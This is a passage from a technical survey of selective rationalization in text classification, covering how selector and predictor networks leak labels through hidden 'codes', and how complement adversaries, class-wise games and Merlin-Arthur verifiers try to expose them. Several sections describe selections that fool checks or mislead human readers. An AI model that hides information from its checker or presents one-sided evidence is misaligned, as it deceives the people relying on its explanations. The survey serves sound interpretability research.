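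SUWR must make its first choice before seeing any of the text, so it begins every text with the same position, or with positions drawn at random in the same way. It can start with the last sentence of each review and decide from there where to look next, but it can't scan the review for the phrase about color and reveal only that. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that when any combination of feature values can occur and the selector may keep only one feature, no leak-free selector can adapt its choice to the input. SUWR also needs a separate selection step for each feature or group of features, which takes a lot of computation on long inputs. They tested SUWR on synthetic data and small images, where a fixed starting point is less of a handicap than in reviews whose relevant sentence can appear anywhere.

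## An adversary that reads the words left out

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network, the complement predictor, which is trained to predict the label from the words the selector left out. It penalizes the selector when this network does well. It does not restrict what the predictor can learn from, as REAL-X does, or what the selector can base its choices on, as SUWR does.

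A pure code leaves nearly all the evidence in the complement. Under the position code, the rationale for the cloudy beer is just "really", so the complement still contains "lots of sediment" and "washed out yellow color". A network that receives those words can easily classify the review as negative. To prevent this, the selector has to move them into the rationale, which makes the rationale a better explanation.

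### Three players and their losses

The mask splits the text into the rationale, R = M ⊙ X, and the complement, Rᶜ = (1 − M) ⊙ X. The predictor trains on rationales to lower its cross-entropy, L_p, and the complement predictor trains on complements to lower its own, L_c. The selector minimizes

L_p + λ_g L_g + λ_s L_s + λ_k L_k,

where the λs are weights and the last three terms are penalties:

- **Gap:** L_g = max(L_p − L_c + h, 0). The complement predictor's loss should exceed the predictor's by at least h.
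- **Length:** L_s = max(Σ m_t − s, 0). The selector should keep at most s words.
- **Continuity:** L_k = max(Σ |m_t − m_{t−1}| − c, 0). The mask should have at most c switches.

(The paper prints L_p and L_c with a minus sign. This must be a slip, because minimizing them would then reward wrong predictions.)

Suppose the margin h and the predictor's loss are both 0.3. If the complement predictor's loss is 0.4, the gap penalty is 0.2. The penalty disappears once the complement predictor's loss reaches 0.6. Guessing between two equally common labels gives a loss of 0.69, so the selector can leave some weak evidence behind without a penalty.

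Training alternates between the players.

1. The selector computes a probability for each word in a batch of texts and draws the masks.
2. The predictor takes a gradient step to lower L_p, and the complement predictor takes one to lower L_c.
3. The selector takes a policy-gradient step toward masks that lower its total loss. In this step, the two networks' accuracies replace L_p and L_c, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and very large values could destabilize training.

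The selector thus cooperates with the predictor and competes with the complement predictor. Without the gap penalty, the method is essentially RNP.

### An earlier adversary with a different aim

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) had independently developed a similar model, described in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, to find personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. They wanted complete explanations. A comment may contain several insults, and one of them is enough to classify it as an attack, so RNP's length penalty encourages the selector to leave out the rest. If a moderator shows a commenter only one insult from a deleted comment, the commenter may conclude that the others were acceptable.

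Their selector pays a penalty of

[ f_c(complement) − f_c(empty text) ]²,

where f_c is the complement predictor's output. The penalty is zero when the words left out have no more effect on the output than a text with every word blanked out. There is no margin, so any remaining insult that changes the output adds to the loss.

On 540 comments annotated by students, the adversary raised recall from 0.49 to 0.58 while precision stayed at 0.48. The resulting F1 of 0.53 was close to the average annotator's 0.55 against the majority. The gain was modest partly because the selector was already keeping more text than necessary. Without the adversary, removing a phrase from a multi-phrase rationale improved the model's objective 65% of the time.

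Carton and colleagues trained their model to predict a score. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* argues that degeneration is a smaller problem in that setting and presents the adversary mainly as a way to prevent degeneration in classification.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* states that a selector achieves the lowest possible total loss if its rationales satisfy sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness. The proof covers the loss terms one at a time.

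With a sufficiently flexible predictor, the lowest L_p is H(Y|R), the uncertainty about the label that remains given the rationale. This can't be lower than H(Y|X), because the rationale comes from the text, and it equals H(Y|X) exactly when the rationale is sufficient. Similarly, the lowest L_c is H(Y|Rᶜ), so the gap penalty is zero exactly when the rationale is comprehensive. The other two penalties are zero when the rationale is compact. A selector that meets all three conditions therefore minimizes every term.

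The converse also holds if some selector can meet all three conditions. Any selector that violates one then has a higher total loss, so every global optimum satisfies all three.

The theorem assumes that both predictors have unlimited capacity and adapt fully to every change in the selector, whereas in practice they take one gradient step at a time. It also applies only to the global optimum, which policy-gradient training may never reach. Sometimes no selector can satisfy the conditions, because reviewers repeat their verdict so often that a short rationale can't include every repetition.

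Even if training satisfied every assumption, the theorem wouldn't rule out all codes. Its conditions concern how much information the rationale and the complement carry about the label, but not whether that information comes from the meaning of the words. A rationale that contains all the evidence and a hidden cue can satisfy these conditions, just as one with only the evidence can.

### Adding the predicted label

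The paper also tested the adversary with its introspective selector, a recurrent network whose initial state is the prediction of a full-text classifier. The selector therefore already has a label that it could encode in the words it selects.

The experiments on full beer reviews used the appearance rating, converted to two classes. A classifier that read the whole review was 87.6% accurate. The table shows percentages for models that kept 10% or 20% of the words.

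| Model | Accuracy at 10% | Precision at 10% | Accuracy at 20% | Recall at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 82.1 | 86.1 | 83.9 | 80.0 |
| RNP with adversary | 83.5 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| Introspective | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.5 | 59.6 |
| Introspective with adversary | 86.2 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 79.4 |

Without the adversary, the introspective model was almost as accurate as the full-text classifier, but when it kept 10% of the words, nearly a third of them were outside the annotated sentences. Adding the adversary raised precision by 17 points and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. We would expect this if the selector had been using irrelevant words to pass on the prediction. RNP had no ready-made prediction to pass on, and the adversary barely changed its precision, though it raised recall by 5 points when RNP kept 20% of the words.

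Precision can't show whether a code remained, because a cue word from an annotated sentence counts as correct. A more direct test is to measure how well a network can predict the label from the complement. The paper reports this accuracy for two harder datasets. One contains only the part of each beer review that describes appearance, so the selector has to find the important words within it. The other contains sentences with two marked entities, and the model chooses among 19 labels for the relation between them. For models without an adversary, the complement accuracy comes from a separate network that had no effect on the selector's training.

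| Selection | Beer, rationale | Beer, complement | Relations, rationale | Relations, complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87.1 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| RNP | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| RNP with adversary | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Introspective | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| Introspective with adversary | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

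In the first row, the selector keeps everything, so the complement is empty and a network can only guess. The resulting scores, 51.3% on the beer reviews and 4.9% on the relations, are the reference points for the other rows.

On the beer reviews, the complement network was 85.8% accurate when it read the words the introspective selector left out, compared with 83.1% when random words were removed. Yet the selector's own predictor was 87.0% accurate on the words it kept, an average of about eight per review. This is strong evidence that the selector and its predictor were using a code. The complement network could have used evidence that remained in the text, the pattern of blanks, or both, but in each case the selection would be a poor explanation.

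The adversary lowered complement accuracy to 73.6%, which is still 22 points above guessing and only 1 point below plain RNP without an adversary. It therefore mostly undid the damage from introspection and left much of the evidence in the complement. On the relations, it lowered complement accuracy from 56.6% to 29.1%, again well above guessing.

On a third task, matching related questions from the Ask Ubuntu forum, the complement was almost as useful as the rationale. The introspective model with an adversary kept 20% of each question. It scored 48.6 at ranking candidate questions with the rationale and 48.4 with the complement, compared with 51.6 for full questions. The paper suggests that these questions contain too many informative words for the selector to include them all. Training was also fragile, so it was done in stages. It began with a classifier for the full text. This classifier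 was then frozen and used as both predictors while the selector learned. Finally, the selector and both predictors were trained together.

### What people could tell from the remaining words

Two human evaluators also judged the complements of the beer descriptions. They read each description with the rationale replaced by asterisks, guessed whether it was positive or negative, and then said whether the remaining words gave them enough information to decide. If the rationale is comprehensive, the remaining words should not be enough.

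They said they lacked enough information in 54.0% of cases for the introspective model with an adversary and 43.5% for RNP. Their guesses were right 58.0% of the time for the new model and 63.5% for RNP. These results favor the new model, but it differs from RNP in two ways, so the results don't show how much the adversary contributed.

People did much worse on these complements than the complement predictor, which reached 73.6%. The predictor may have learned weak regularities that people overlook, such as which beer styles tend to get high ratings. It may also have learned from the number and position of the blanks, which people could see but had no reason to treat as a signal.

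The paper's most direct attempt to show a code in RNP is less convincing. With tight limits on length and on the number of separate phrases, RNP tended to select color words. It kept "dark-brown/black color" from a positive review, while the new model kept "huge tan" and "thick lacing". The paper suggests that RNP's selector and predictor had split the colors between the two labels. But a selector can only choose colors that appear in the review, and a short description may mention just one or two. The colors may have been weak evidence about the rating instead. A good code would have brought RNP's accuracy close to the 82.3% of a full-text classifier, but it reached only 76.4%.

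### Which codes the complement exposes

Zheng and colleagues object that a selector can include all the evidence, as the gap penalty requires, and still signal the label by adding the text's first word for a positive prediction and its first two words for a negative one.

Whether this works depends on what the complement predictor receives. In the three-player game, each selected word becomes a blank in the complement. The complement predictor can therefore recover the mask, as Jacovi and Goldberg note that the predictor can. Any information that the mask carries about the label is in the complement too:

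H(Y|Rᶜ) ≤ H(Y|M).

To detect the cue that Zheng and colleagues describe, the complement predictor only has to check whether the second word is blank. If the cue reveals the label as well as the full text does, both predictors can reach the same loss, and the gap penalty stays at its full value, h. A selector that keeps the same evidence without the cue incurs a smaller penalty, as long as its choice of evidence doesn't also reveal the label. So when blanks are visible, an ideal adversary penalizes this code even if the rationale contains all the evidence.

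A code based on the type of token is harder to expose. Suppose the selector adds a comma to the rationale for one class and a full stop for the other. The complement shows that a token is missing but not which one. If the review had only one comma and one full stop, the mark left in the complement reveals which was taken. Otherwise, the complement predictor has to infer the missing token from its neighbors, and a blank between "cloudy" and "lots of sediment" is probably a comma. A selector that adds "a" for one class and "the" for the other would be harder to detect, since both words often fit the same blank.

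When the adversary misses such a cue, the gap penalty gives the selector a stronger incentive to use it than RNP does. The cue lowers L_p but leaves L_c unchanged, so it widens the gap. As long as the gap is smaller than h, each unit decrease in L_p lowers the selector's loss by 1 + λ_g, compared with 1 in RNP.

Some models might delete the unwanted words and join the remaining text instead of leaving blanks. The table compares the two designs when the rationale already contains all the evidence.

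| Cue added to the evidence | Blanks stay in the text | Text closes up |
|---|---|---|
| Position of an extra word | Exposed | Lost to the predictor too, unless the word itself suggests where it stood |
| Number of extra words | Exposed | Mostly hidden, because the complement predictor doesn't know the original length |
| Comma or full stop | Partly exposed | Mostly hidden |

Leaving the blanks in place creates a problem that Carton and colleagues noticed in their own model and call an "unfair advantage". A selector that works correctly marks every insult and nothing else, so a comment with blanks in it is probably an attack. The complement predictor can then classify comments correctly even when every insult is gone, and the selector is penalized even though it marked the right words.

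Their remedy is to swap masks between comments while the adversary trains. In each batch, about half the comments receive another comment's mask, and high-scoring comments are paired with low-scoring ones. If attacks and harmless comments are equally common, blanks then become equally common in both, and the adversary has to rely on the words. But an adversary trained this way also learns to ignore a position code, so it would miss the rationale with an added cue. A designer has to choose between penalizing some selections that contain no code and missing some that do.

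The adversary can also discourage a selector from omitting evidence against its own prediction. Suppose a review praises a beer's color and criticizes its foam, and the selector keeps only the remark that matches its predicted label. If the rationale has room for all the evidence for that label, leftover praise appears only in reviews that the selector classified as negative. The complement predictor can then learn to associate leftover praise with a negative label, and the selector has to include both remarks to prevent this. With a tighter length limit, some praise would also remain in the complements of positive reviews, which would weaken the association.

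However, including everything that predicts the label isn't always desirable. Chang and colleagues added a comma or a full stop to the start of film-review sentences so that the punctuation correlated with the label. They left out the three-player model because it would "obviously fail". Any punctuation the selector left out would help the complement predictor. The original paper has a milder example, in which the model selected "loans" from a sentence about working for a software company to pay off college loans. The word has nothing to do with the relation between "software" and "company", but according to the paper, such words may be correlated with the labels in the dataset.

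### Results as a baseline

In later comparisons, the adversary didn't reliably bring rationales closer to human annotations. *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) reports that on Amazon reviews, the adversary raised F1 from RNP's 23.8 to 36.0, but adding the introspective selector lowered it to 16.2. On beer reviews with correlated ratings, the adversary barely changed F1 averaged over five aspects when rationales had 20 words, and lowered it when they had 10. The paper attributes this to the instability of policy-gradient training. Yu and colleagues also found mixed results, with a gain on film reviews but a loss of about 5 F1 points on beer appearance.

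Policy gradients can't be the whole explanation, though. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) trained both models without policy gradients, using the pretrained language model RoBERTa. On professional biographies and human rights cases, the adversary improved classification by about 1 point, but the selections included less of the text marked in the reference annotations.

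*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* gives the clearest example of the trade-off, comparing the two models on film reviews with BERT. Removing the highest-scoring words lowered the predicted probability of the correct label by an average of 0.35 with the adversary and 0.21 without it. The larger drop is the effect the gap penalty should have, but F1 against human annotations fell from 44.9 to 42.2 with the adversary.

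The same paper replaces the three players with one network that classifies the full text and scores each word's importance. The scores count as better when the network can recognize the label from the high-scoring words but not from the rest. The classifier learns only from complete texts, so it isn't trained to decode cues in the selection. On the film reviews, the drop in probability rose to 0.85 and F1 to 46.6. However, the scores could still exploit the classifier's existing quirks, as they can with REAL-X.

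## Games in which selectors argue for different classes

A code works only if selections from one class look different from selections from the other. If a comma stands for "positive", an opposing selector can break the code by picking commas from negative reviews. Two methods train such an opponent and send its selections to the same network as the first selector's. The complement predictor, by contrast, receives the words that the first selector left out.

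### Two selectors for every class

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first of these methods, class-wise adversarial rationalization (CAR), which produces a separate rationale for each class. From one beer review with a positive appearance rating, CAR picked "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" to support the positive label and "really light body like water" to support the negative one.

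Each class has three players. For the positive class, they are:

- **Factual selector:** picks words from positive reviews to support the label "positive".
- **Counterfactual selector:** picks words from negative reviews to support the same label, "positive".
- **Discriminator:** receives one rationale and outputs d, the probability that it came from the factual selector.

A second group of three does the same for the negative class. With Z_f and Z_c for the factual and counterfactual rationales, the positive-class discriminator minimizes

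−P(positive) E[ log d(Z_f) | positive ] − P(negative) E[ log(1 − d(Z_c)) | negative ].

The factual selector maximizes E[ d(Z_f) | positive ] and the counterfactual selector maximizes E[ d(Z_c) | negative ], both under limits on length and continuity. The factual selector therefore cooperates with the discriminator, much as RNP's selector does with its predictor, while the counterfactual selector works against both.

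In practice, one network per class fills both selector roles, with the true label as an extra input to distinguish them. The label is unknown at test time, so CAR always uses the factual role. The positive-class network therefore selects evidence from negative reviews in a role trained only on positive reviews. Chang and colleagues justify this by arguing that both roles end up favoring the same words.

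### What the opponent can copy

Their Theorem 1 treats a text as a set of words that occur independently of each other within each class, and assumes that the selectors choose each word independently too. Let p be the share of positive reviews in which the factual selector shows a given word, and Q the share of negative reviews that contain it. The counterfactual selector's best response is to show the word in a share

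q = min(p, Q)

of negative reviews. It matches the factual selector as closely as it can, but it can't show a word that isn't in the text.

This example uses an invented vocabulary and equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The factual selector is allowed to show an average of 0.4 tokens per review, and each row is for a selector that shows only one kind of token. The last column is the discriminator's average output on positive reviews, which the factual selector maximizes.

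| Token | Positive reviews with it | Negative reviews with it | Factual selector shows it in | Best copy | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gorgeous" | 40% | 5% | 40% | 5% | 0.59 |
| "head" | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 0.50 |
| comma | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0.50 |
| "watery" | 5% | 35% | 5% | 5% | 0.50 |

When the discriminator receives "gorgeous", it outputs 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 0.89. When it receives an empty rationale, it outputs 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95), or 0.39. Its average output over positive reviews is 0.59. The opponent copies the other three tokens perfectly, so the discriminator does no better than chance on them, and "gorgeous" is the best choice.

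On this basis, the paper concludes that CAR "will not suffer from degeneration". The argument works well for a comma and extends to simple codes based on the first word, the number of words or an empty selection. Nearly every review has a first word, so a selector working on either class can show it.

### Results on reviews

Chang and colleagues compared CAR with RNP and with a method that trains one selector per class to move a fixed full-text classifier's prediction toward that class. The table gives F1 for the rationale that supports the true label. The models kept about 20% of the words in Amazon reviews and 10% to 12% in beer reviews.

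| Reviews | RNP | Fixed classifier | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 29.5 | 39.8 | 43.6 |
| Amazon electronics | 31.3 | 38.8 | 46.4 |
| Beer appearance | 56.2 | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| Beer aroma | 57.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| Beer palate | 47.5 | 29.4 | 50.9 |

The Amazon comparison favors CAR. The reference rationale is the text after "pros:" in a positive review or after "cons:" in a negative one, and RNP may reasonably select from both lists. CAR produces a rationale for each side, and the true label determines which one is scored. On aroma, selecting text from only one side probably hurt CAR, because the annotated passages often mix praise and criticism.

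In a separate test, people saw only the rationale and had to name both the aspect and the sentiment. They succeeded more often with CAR than with RNP on five of six beer and hotel aspects, again with aroma as the exception.

None of these experiments tests directly for codes. Evaluation on the beer annotations could even miss one, because 923 of the 936 annotated appearance reviews are positive. F1 therefore barely reflects what CAR selects from negative reviews.

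### Codes that are hard to copy

The formula for the best copy also implies that the protection fails when texts of the other class rarely contain the signal. Suppose negative reviews tend to be longer. The selector for the negative class could keep the 150th token, whatever it is, and most positive reviews would be too short to have one. When the label is a beer's smell rating, praise for its taste also remains a usable signal, because taste and smell ratings are correlated.

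Other codes survive because Theorem 1's assumptions fail. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) object that words in real texts are correlated and that a word's importance depends on its context. They build two datasets in which an opponent can't easily copy a code.

The first has 14 images, seven per class. In class A, six images each show a different fish, and the seventh shows six fruits. In class B, six images each show one of those fruits, and the seventh shows all six fish. A selector that may show one item per image can use any fish to signal class A and any fruit to signal class B. No single fish is evidence for either class, since it appears once in each. But only one image in class B contains any fish, so an opponent can copy the signal in only one of the seven images. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, it could copy it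 in only one of 100.

Reviews could have this structure if many short reviews in one class each named a different brewery and one long review in the other class listed them all.

In the second dataset, the signal is present but hard to find. Each class A image has k nonzero pixels whose values add up to a fixed number s. Each has a matching class B image that contains the same k values among many others. The selector shows all k nonzero pixels for class A and any k + 1 pixels for class B, and the classifier checks the count and the sum. To imitate class A, an opponent working on a class B image must find k pixels that add up to s. This is the subset sum problem, which has no known fast solution in general.

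Wäldchen and colleagues doubt that such codes will often arise in practice, because the selector and classifier would have to learn a code during training that also works on new data. They conjecture that when a dataset's exploitable feature sets are hard to identify, they will also be hard for a selector to find.

### A helpful selector and a deceptive one

Their own method, the Merlin-Arthur classifier, is named after a type of proof system in computer science. It has a single classifier, Arthur, for all the classes. One selector, Merlin, picks features that lead Arthur to the correct class, and another, Morgana, picks features that lead it to a wrong one. The attacking selector in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* plays a similar role to Morgana's. Arthur isn't told which selector picked the features, and it can answer "don't know".

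Suppose the classes are "boat" and "island", and every image contains both sea and sky. Merlin might begin with a code, showing the sea for boats and the sky for islands. Morgana can then make Arthur answer "island" by showing him the sky from a boat image. Training penalizes that error, so Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin can then no longer use the code and has to show the boat.

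With A for the probabilities that Arthur assigns, its training loss is

(1 − γ) · [ −log A(correct) on Merlin's selection ] + γ · [ −log( A(correct) + A(don't know) ) on Morgana's selection ].

The weight γ sets how much resisting deception matters. Two error rates, both measurable on test data, then describe the trained system:

- **Completeness:** in each class, Arthur is right on Merlin's selections at least 1 − ε_c of the time.
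- **Soundness:** in each class, Morgana's selections lead Arthur to the wrong class at most ε_s of the time. "Don't know" does not count as an error here.

From these rates, Wäldchen and colleagues derive a lower bound on precision. To define precision, take a random text and the feature Merlin selects from it, then draw another text that contains the same feature. Precision is the probability that the two texts have the same class. It measures what the feature itself indicates, without the information that Merlin chose it, so a pure code has low precision. Their Theorem 2.11 states that

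precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ ε_s / α) / (1 − ε_c + κ ε_s / (α B)).

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The other two constants correspond to the two kinds of code that are hard to copy. The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures how much more a set of features is concentrated in a few texts of one class than in the other, and it equals 6 in the fish and fruit example. The relative success rate, α, compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on texts that contain a feature Merlin uses successfully, and it would be tiny in the subset sum example.

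The table shows what the bound guarantees with two equally common classes and error rates of 5% for both completeness and soundness.

| κ | α | Precision at least | Information about the label at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 6 | 1 | 71% | 0.13 bits |
| 6 | 0.5 | 56% | 0.01 bits |
| 91 | 1 | 12% | none |

The last row matters for text. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed the number of different selections a text allows, which is 91 for blocks of ten tokens in a 100-token review. If nothing more is known about κ, the guarantee is worthless. Unlike CAR's theorem, the bound doesn't require optimal players or independent features. But Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), who extend the bound to more than two classes in *Neural Concept Verifier*, acknowledge that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data. They use the theory as motivation and don't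 calculate the bound in their experiments.

### Tests on census records and digits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the method on a deliberately discriminatory task. The classifier had to accept men and reject women using one feature from each person's census record, and Merlin was penalized for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana's term in the loss, Merlin developed a code by showing education for men and working hours for women. When the researchers required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed the person's sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty stopped this, but accuracy then fell to 45%, about the same as guessing.

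They had removed marital status and family relationship from the records for this test. With those features restored, Merlin could hide the person's sex and still reach 71% accuracy, mostly by showing the relationship. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because relationship and sex are already correlated in the data, and an opponent can only break correlations that the selector creates.

On pairs of handwritten digits, Turan and colleagues could estimate precision directly by finding other images with the same selected pixels. With κ and α assumed to be small constants, the bound stayed below the measured precision. It was tight for large selections and loose for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits. They didn't test the method on text, where precision would be difficult to estimate this way because a ten-word phrase rarely occurs twice. They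 also report that the pixel-based version scales poorly to large images.

### One-sided evidence

A high-precision phrase usually indicates the class, but the rest of the text may still point to a different one. *Don't be fooled* examines this problem for explanations that depend on a chosen class. In one example, a patient has a 55% chance of being readmitted, based on a hospital discharge summary that includes the phrase "denies chest pain". An explanation that omits "denies" could make the chance look like 80%.

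An opponent offers some protection against this trick because it can also hide "denies" in the records of patients who were not readmitted, which makes "chest pain" weaker evidence. But a selector still doesn't have to include separate evidence for the other side, so one arguing for "negative" can show a complaint and leave out the praise.

Using the predicted class instead of the true label prevents label leakage on average, but the selection can still exaggerate the predicted class in individual cases. The paper proves this with an example that has two yes-or-no features and three classes. We can read the features as praise and complaint in a beer review, and the classes as positive, neutral and negative ratings. A review with praise and no complaint is always positive. Any other review has a 50% chance of being positive, 25% of being neutral and 25% of being negative, so the prediction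 is always "positive". The explanation shows the praise if there is any, and otherwise shows whether there is a complaint.

| Praise | Complaint | Share of reviews | Chance of "positive" from the feature shown | Chance from both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 75% | 50% |
| Yes | No | 40% | 75% | 100% |
| No | Yes | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| No | No | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The explanation makes the predicted class look too likely in half of the reviews.

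CAR's human evaluation shows how persuasive such selections can be. The next table shows how often, as a percentage, people chose the sentiment CAR's rationale was meant to support, whether or not they identified the aspect correctly.

| Aspect | Rationale for the true label | Rationale for the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 85 | 68 |
| Beer aroma | 81 | 59 |
| Beer palate | 85 | 69 |
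| Hotel location | 83 | 53 |
| Hotel service | 93 | 56 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 96 | 62 |

Chang and colleagues count both columns as successes, since CAR is supposed to find the best case for either label. But the second column shows that someone who sees only one rationale can be misled. People chose the wrong sentiment more than half the time on every aspect, even though the instructions warned that some selections were meant to trick them. Many of these rationales came from the wrong part of the review. For cleanliness, people named both the intended sentiment and the correct aspect only 8% of the time.

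The Merlin-Arthur theory excludes part of the problem by assuming that the input fully determines the label. No selection can then make the true class look more likely than the full input does. Real ratings don't satisfy this assumption, since two people can write nearly the same review and give different scores. Merlin's training objective depends on the true label, so it could learn to pick praise from one such review and criticism from the other, and completeness would be high. But Morgana could make the opposite choices, which would lower soundness. Completeness alone is therefore not a safe measure of a selector that has access to the label.

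Readers can use class-specific rationales most safely by comparing the rationales for every class, together with the probabilities from the full text. *Don't be fooled* cautions that this may be an unrealistic amount of work. It suggests that these rationales are more useful when the question concerns the same class for every input, such as which parts of a molecule help it inhibit the growth of a bacterium.

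## How joint training locks in a poor selection

A selector and a predictor can settle on poor words even when the selector's choices don't encode the label. In what Yu and colleagues call interlocking, the predictor has been trained only on the current selections, so switching to better ones raises the loss.

When a selection is interlocked, training leaves the two networks at a higher loss than they could reach with better words. A code, by contrast, can be the best solution to the training objective.

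### Two sentences and two predictors

Suppose every review has two sentences and the selector keeps one. Sentence 1 is the better evidence for the label. The predictor can specialize in either sentence. The table gives the loss for each combination of the selector's choice and the predictor's specialization in an example from Yu and colleagues.

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
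|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose training has reached the combination with a loss of 2, although the best combination has a loss of 1. If only the selector switches to sentence 1, the loss rises to 10, and if only the predictor switches, it rises to 20. Neither network can lower the loss alone, so this combination is a Nash equilibrium, just like the better one.

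A selector can also choose at random, keeping sentence 1 with probability p. The average loss is then 20 − 19p with the first predictor and 2 + 8p with the second. If the predictor always adapts as well as it can to the selector, the loss is

L*(p) = min(20 − 19p, 2 + 8p).

The loss is 2 at p = 0, rises to about 7.3 at p = 2/3, and falls to 1 at p = 1, so both ends are local minima. A selector that starts out choosing each sentence half the time is on the side of the peak that slopes down to the worse minimum, at p = 0. The best predictor for this selector is the one fitted to sentence 2, with a loss of 6, and every small step toward sentence 1 raises the loss.

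The trap depends on the predictor having to specialize. A predictor that matched each specialist on its own sentence would have a loss of p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p, which falls from 2 to 1 as p rises, so the selector could move to sentence 1 without the loss ever increasing. Most neural networks have enough capacity to learn both kinds of sentence, but this doesn't help if the selector always keeps sentence 2, because the predictor is then never trained on sentence 1.

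### Why the loss is concave

Theorem 1 in the same paper generalizes the example. Let π be the selector's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each possible mask for each text, and let θ be the predictor's parameters. The expected loss is

L(π, θ) = E[ Σ π(m | X) · loss of predictor θ on m ⊙ X ],

where the sum runs over the masks m. For a fixed predictor, this is linear in π. Let L*(π) be the loss with the best predictor for π. The theorem states that L* is concave, so its curve never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points.

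To prove it, take two policies, π₁ and π₂, and a mixture that follows π₁ with probability β and π₂ otherwise. Let θ_β be the best predictor for the mixture. Then

L*(mixture) = β L(π₁, θ_β) + (1 − β) L(π₂, θ_β) ≥ β L*(π₁) + (1 − β) L*(π₂).

The inequality holds because a predictor shared by both policies can't do better on either than a predictor trained for that policy alone. In the two-sentence example, the straight line between the ends is 2 − p, and at p = 2/3 the actual loss is 6 above it. RNP's penalties for length and switches don't affect the result, since their expected values are linear in the policy too.

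Apart from flat stretches, a concave loss has its minima at the corners, where the selector's choice for every text is certain. There can be a great many corners, and gradient descent may stop at a bad one. But the theorem doesn't prove that a bad corner is a local minimum, because a linear loss such as 2 − p is also concave and has only one minimum. The theorem also applies to the selector's probabilities, while training adjusts the weights of the network that computes them. And if the selector decides on each token independently, the loss is concave in each token's probability with the others held fixed, but not necessarily in all of them together.

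Joint training can lock in a code in the same way, where the position of the selected word reveals the label. Suppose a selector keeps the first word of a positive review with probability β and the last word otherwise, and does the reverse for negative reviews. If the words themselves carry no information about the label and the classes are equally common, the best predictor's cross-entropy is 0.69 at β = 0.5, 0.33 at β = 0.9 and zero at β = 1 or, by symmetry, β = 0. A small accidental shift from β = 0.5 in either direction lowers the loss, so training can amplify it.

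Liu and colleagues give a possible example in *FR*, where RNP selected only a dash from a review with a negative aroma rating and still predicted the label correctly. They suggest that the untrained selector had happened to pick dashes from negative reviews, the predictor learned to treat a dash as a sign of a negative label, and the selector then picked more dashes. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues describe such effects as a sampling bias, in which selection links words to a label unrelated to their meaning.

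### Why soft attention has a better-shaped loss

An attention-based predictor receives the whole text, with each sentence's vector multiplied by a weight α, and the weights add up to 1. When both sentences have a weight of 0.5, the predictor receives both at half strength. At p = 0.5, RNP's predictor receives only one of them each time, chosen at random. Positions between the corners are therefore much more useful with attention than with random selection.

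Theorem 2 gives three conditions under which the attention loss, again with the best predictor for each set of weights, is convex:

1. **Strong convexity:** For any fixed predictor, the loss curves upward in α at a rate of at least μ. The loss halfway between two sets of weights must be lower than the average of their losses by at least μ/8 times the squared distance between them.
2. **Bounded regret:** A predictor tuned to weights α′ but used with weights α has a loss at most (l/2) E‖α − α′‖² higher than a predictor tuned to α.
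3. **Balance:** μ is at least as large as l.

The first condition makes the loss convex for each predictor. The second limits how much a predictor can gain by specializing. Specializing makes RNP's loss concave, and the third condition ensures that the convexity outweighs this effect. Yu and colleagues point out that the second condition is easier to meet when the predictor's capacity is limited. At the extreme, a predictor with a constant output has l = 0.

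But such a predictor also causes a problem for the first condition. Almost any network ignores the text at some setting of its weights, and the loss then doesn't depend on α, so μ would have to be zero. The proof only needs the first condition to hold for predictors that are the best response to some set of attention weights, which is more plausible, but nobody has checked the conditions for the networks used in practice.

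Yu and colleagues also prove that the loss is convex in a special case where the predictor is unlimited and no two word vectors point in the same direction. Such a predictor can recognize any word with a weight above zero, however small, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction. Any mixture of two sets of weights therefore carries at least as much information as either set. But the loss is also flat wherever every sentence has some weight, since a weight of 0.001 is as good as 0.999. The selector avoids the trap, but the loss doesn't push it toward the better sentence.

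This is one way the attention optimum can be unfaithful. More generally, a predictor can usually do better with some access to both sentences than with full access to one, so the loss tends to be lowest when attention is split between them. Yu and colleagues sketch a case where the weaker sentence has the larger weight at this minimum, so taking the largest weight as the explanation would pick the wrong sentence. Attention also gives up RNP's guarantee that the predictor never sees the unselected text.

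Some models, such as those in Treviso and Martins's *The Explanation Game*, use a form of attention that sets many weights to exactly zero. Yu and colleagues argue that these models can interlock too, because the predictor is not trained on words with zero weight.

### A2R: one set of weights for two predictors

At the corners, where all the weight is on one sentence, attention and selection have the same loss. Between the corners, the selection loss is concave and the attention loss is convex. Yu and colleagues designed A2R (attention-to-rationale) to train on a loss between the two.

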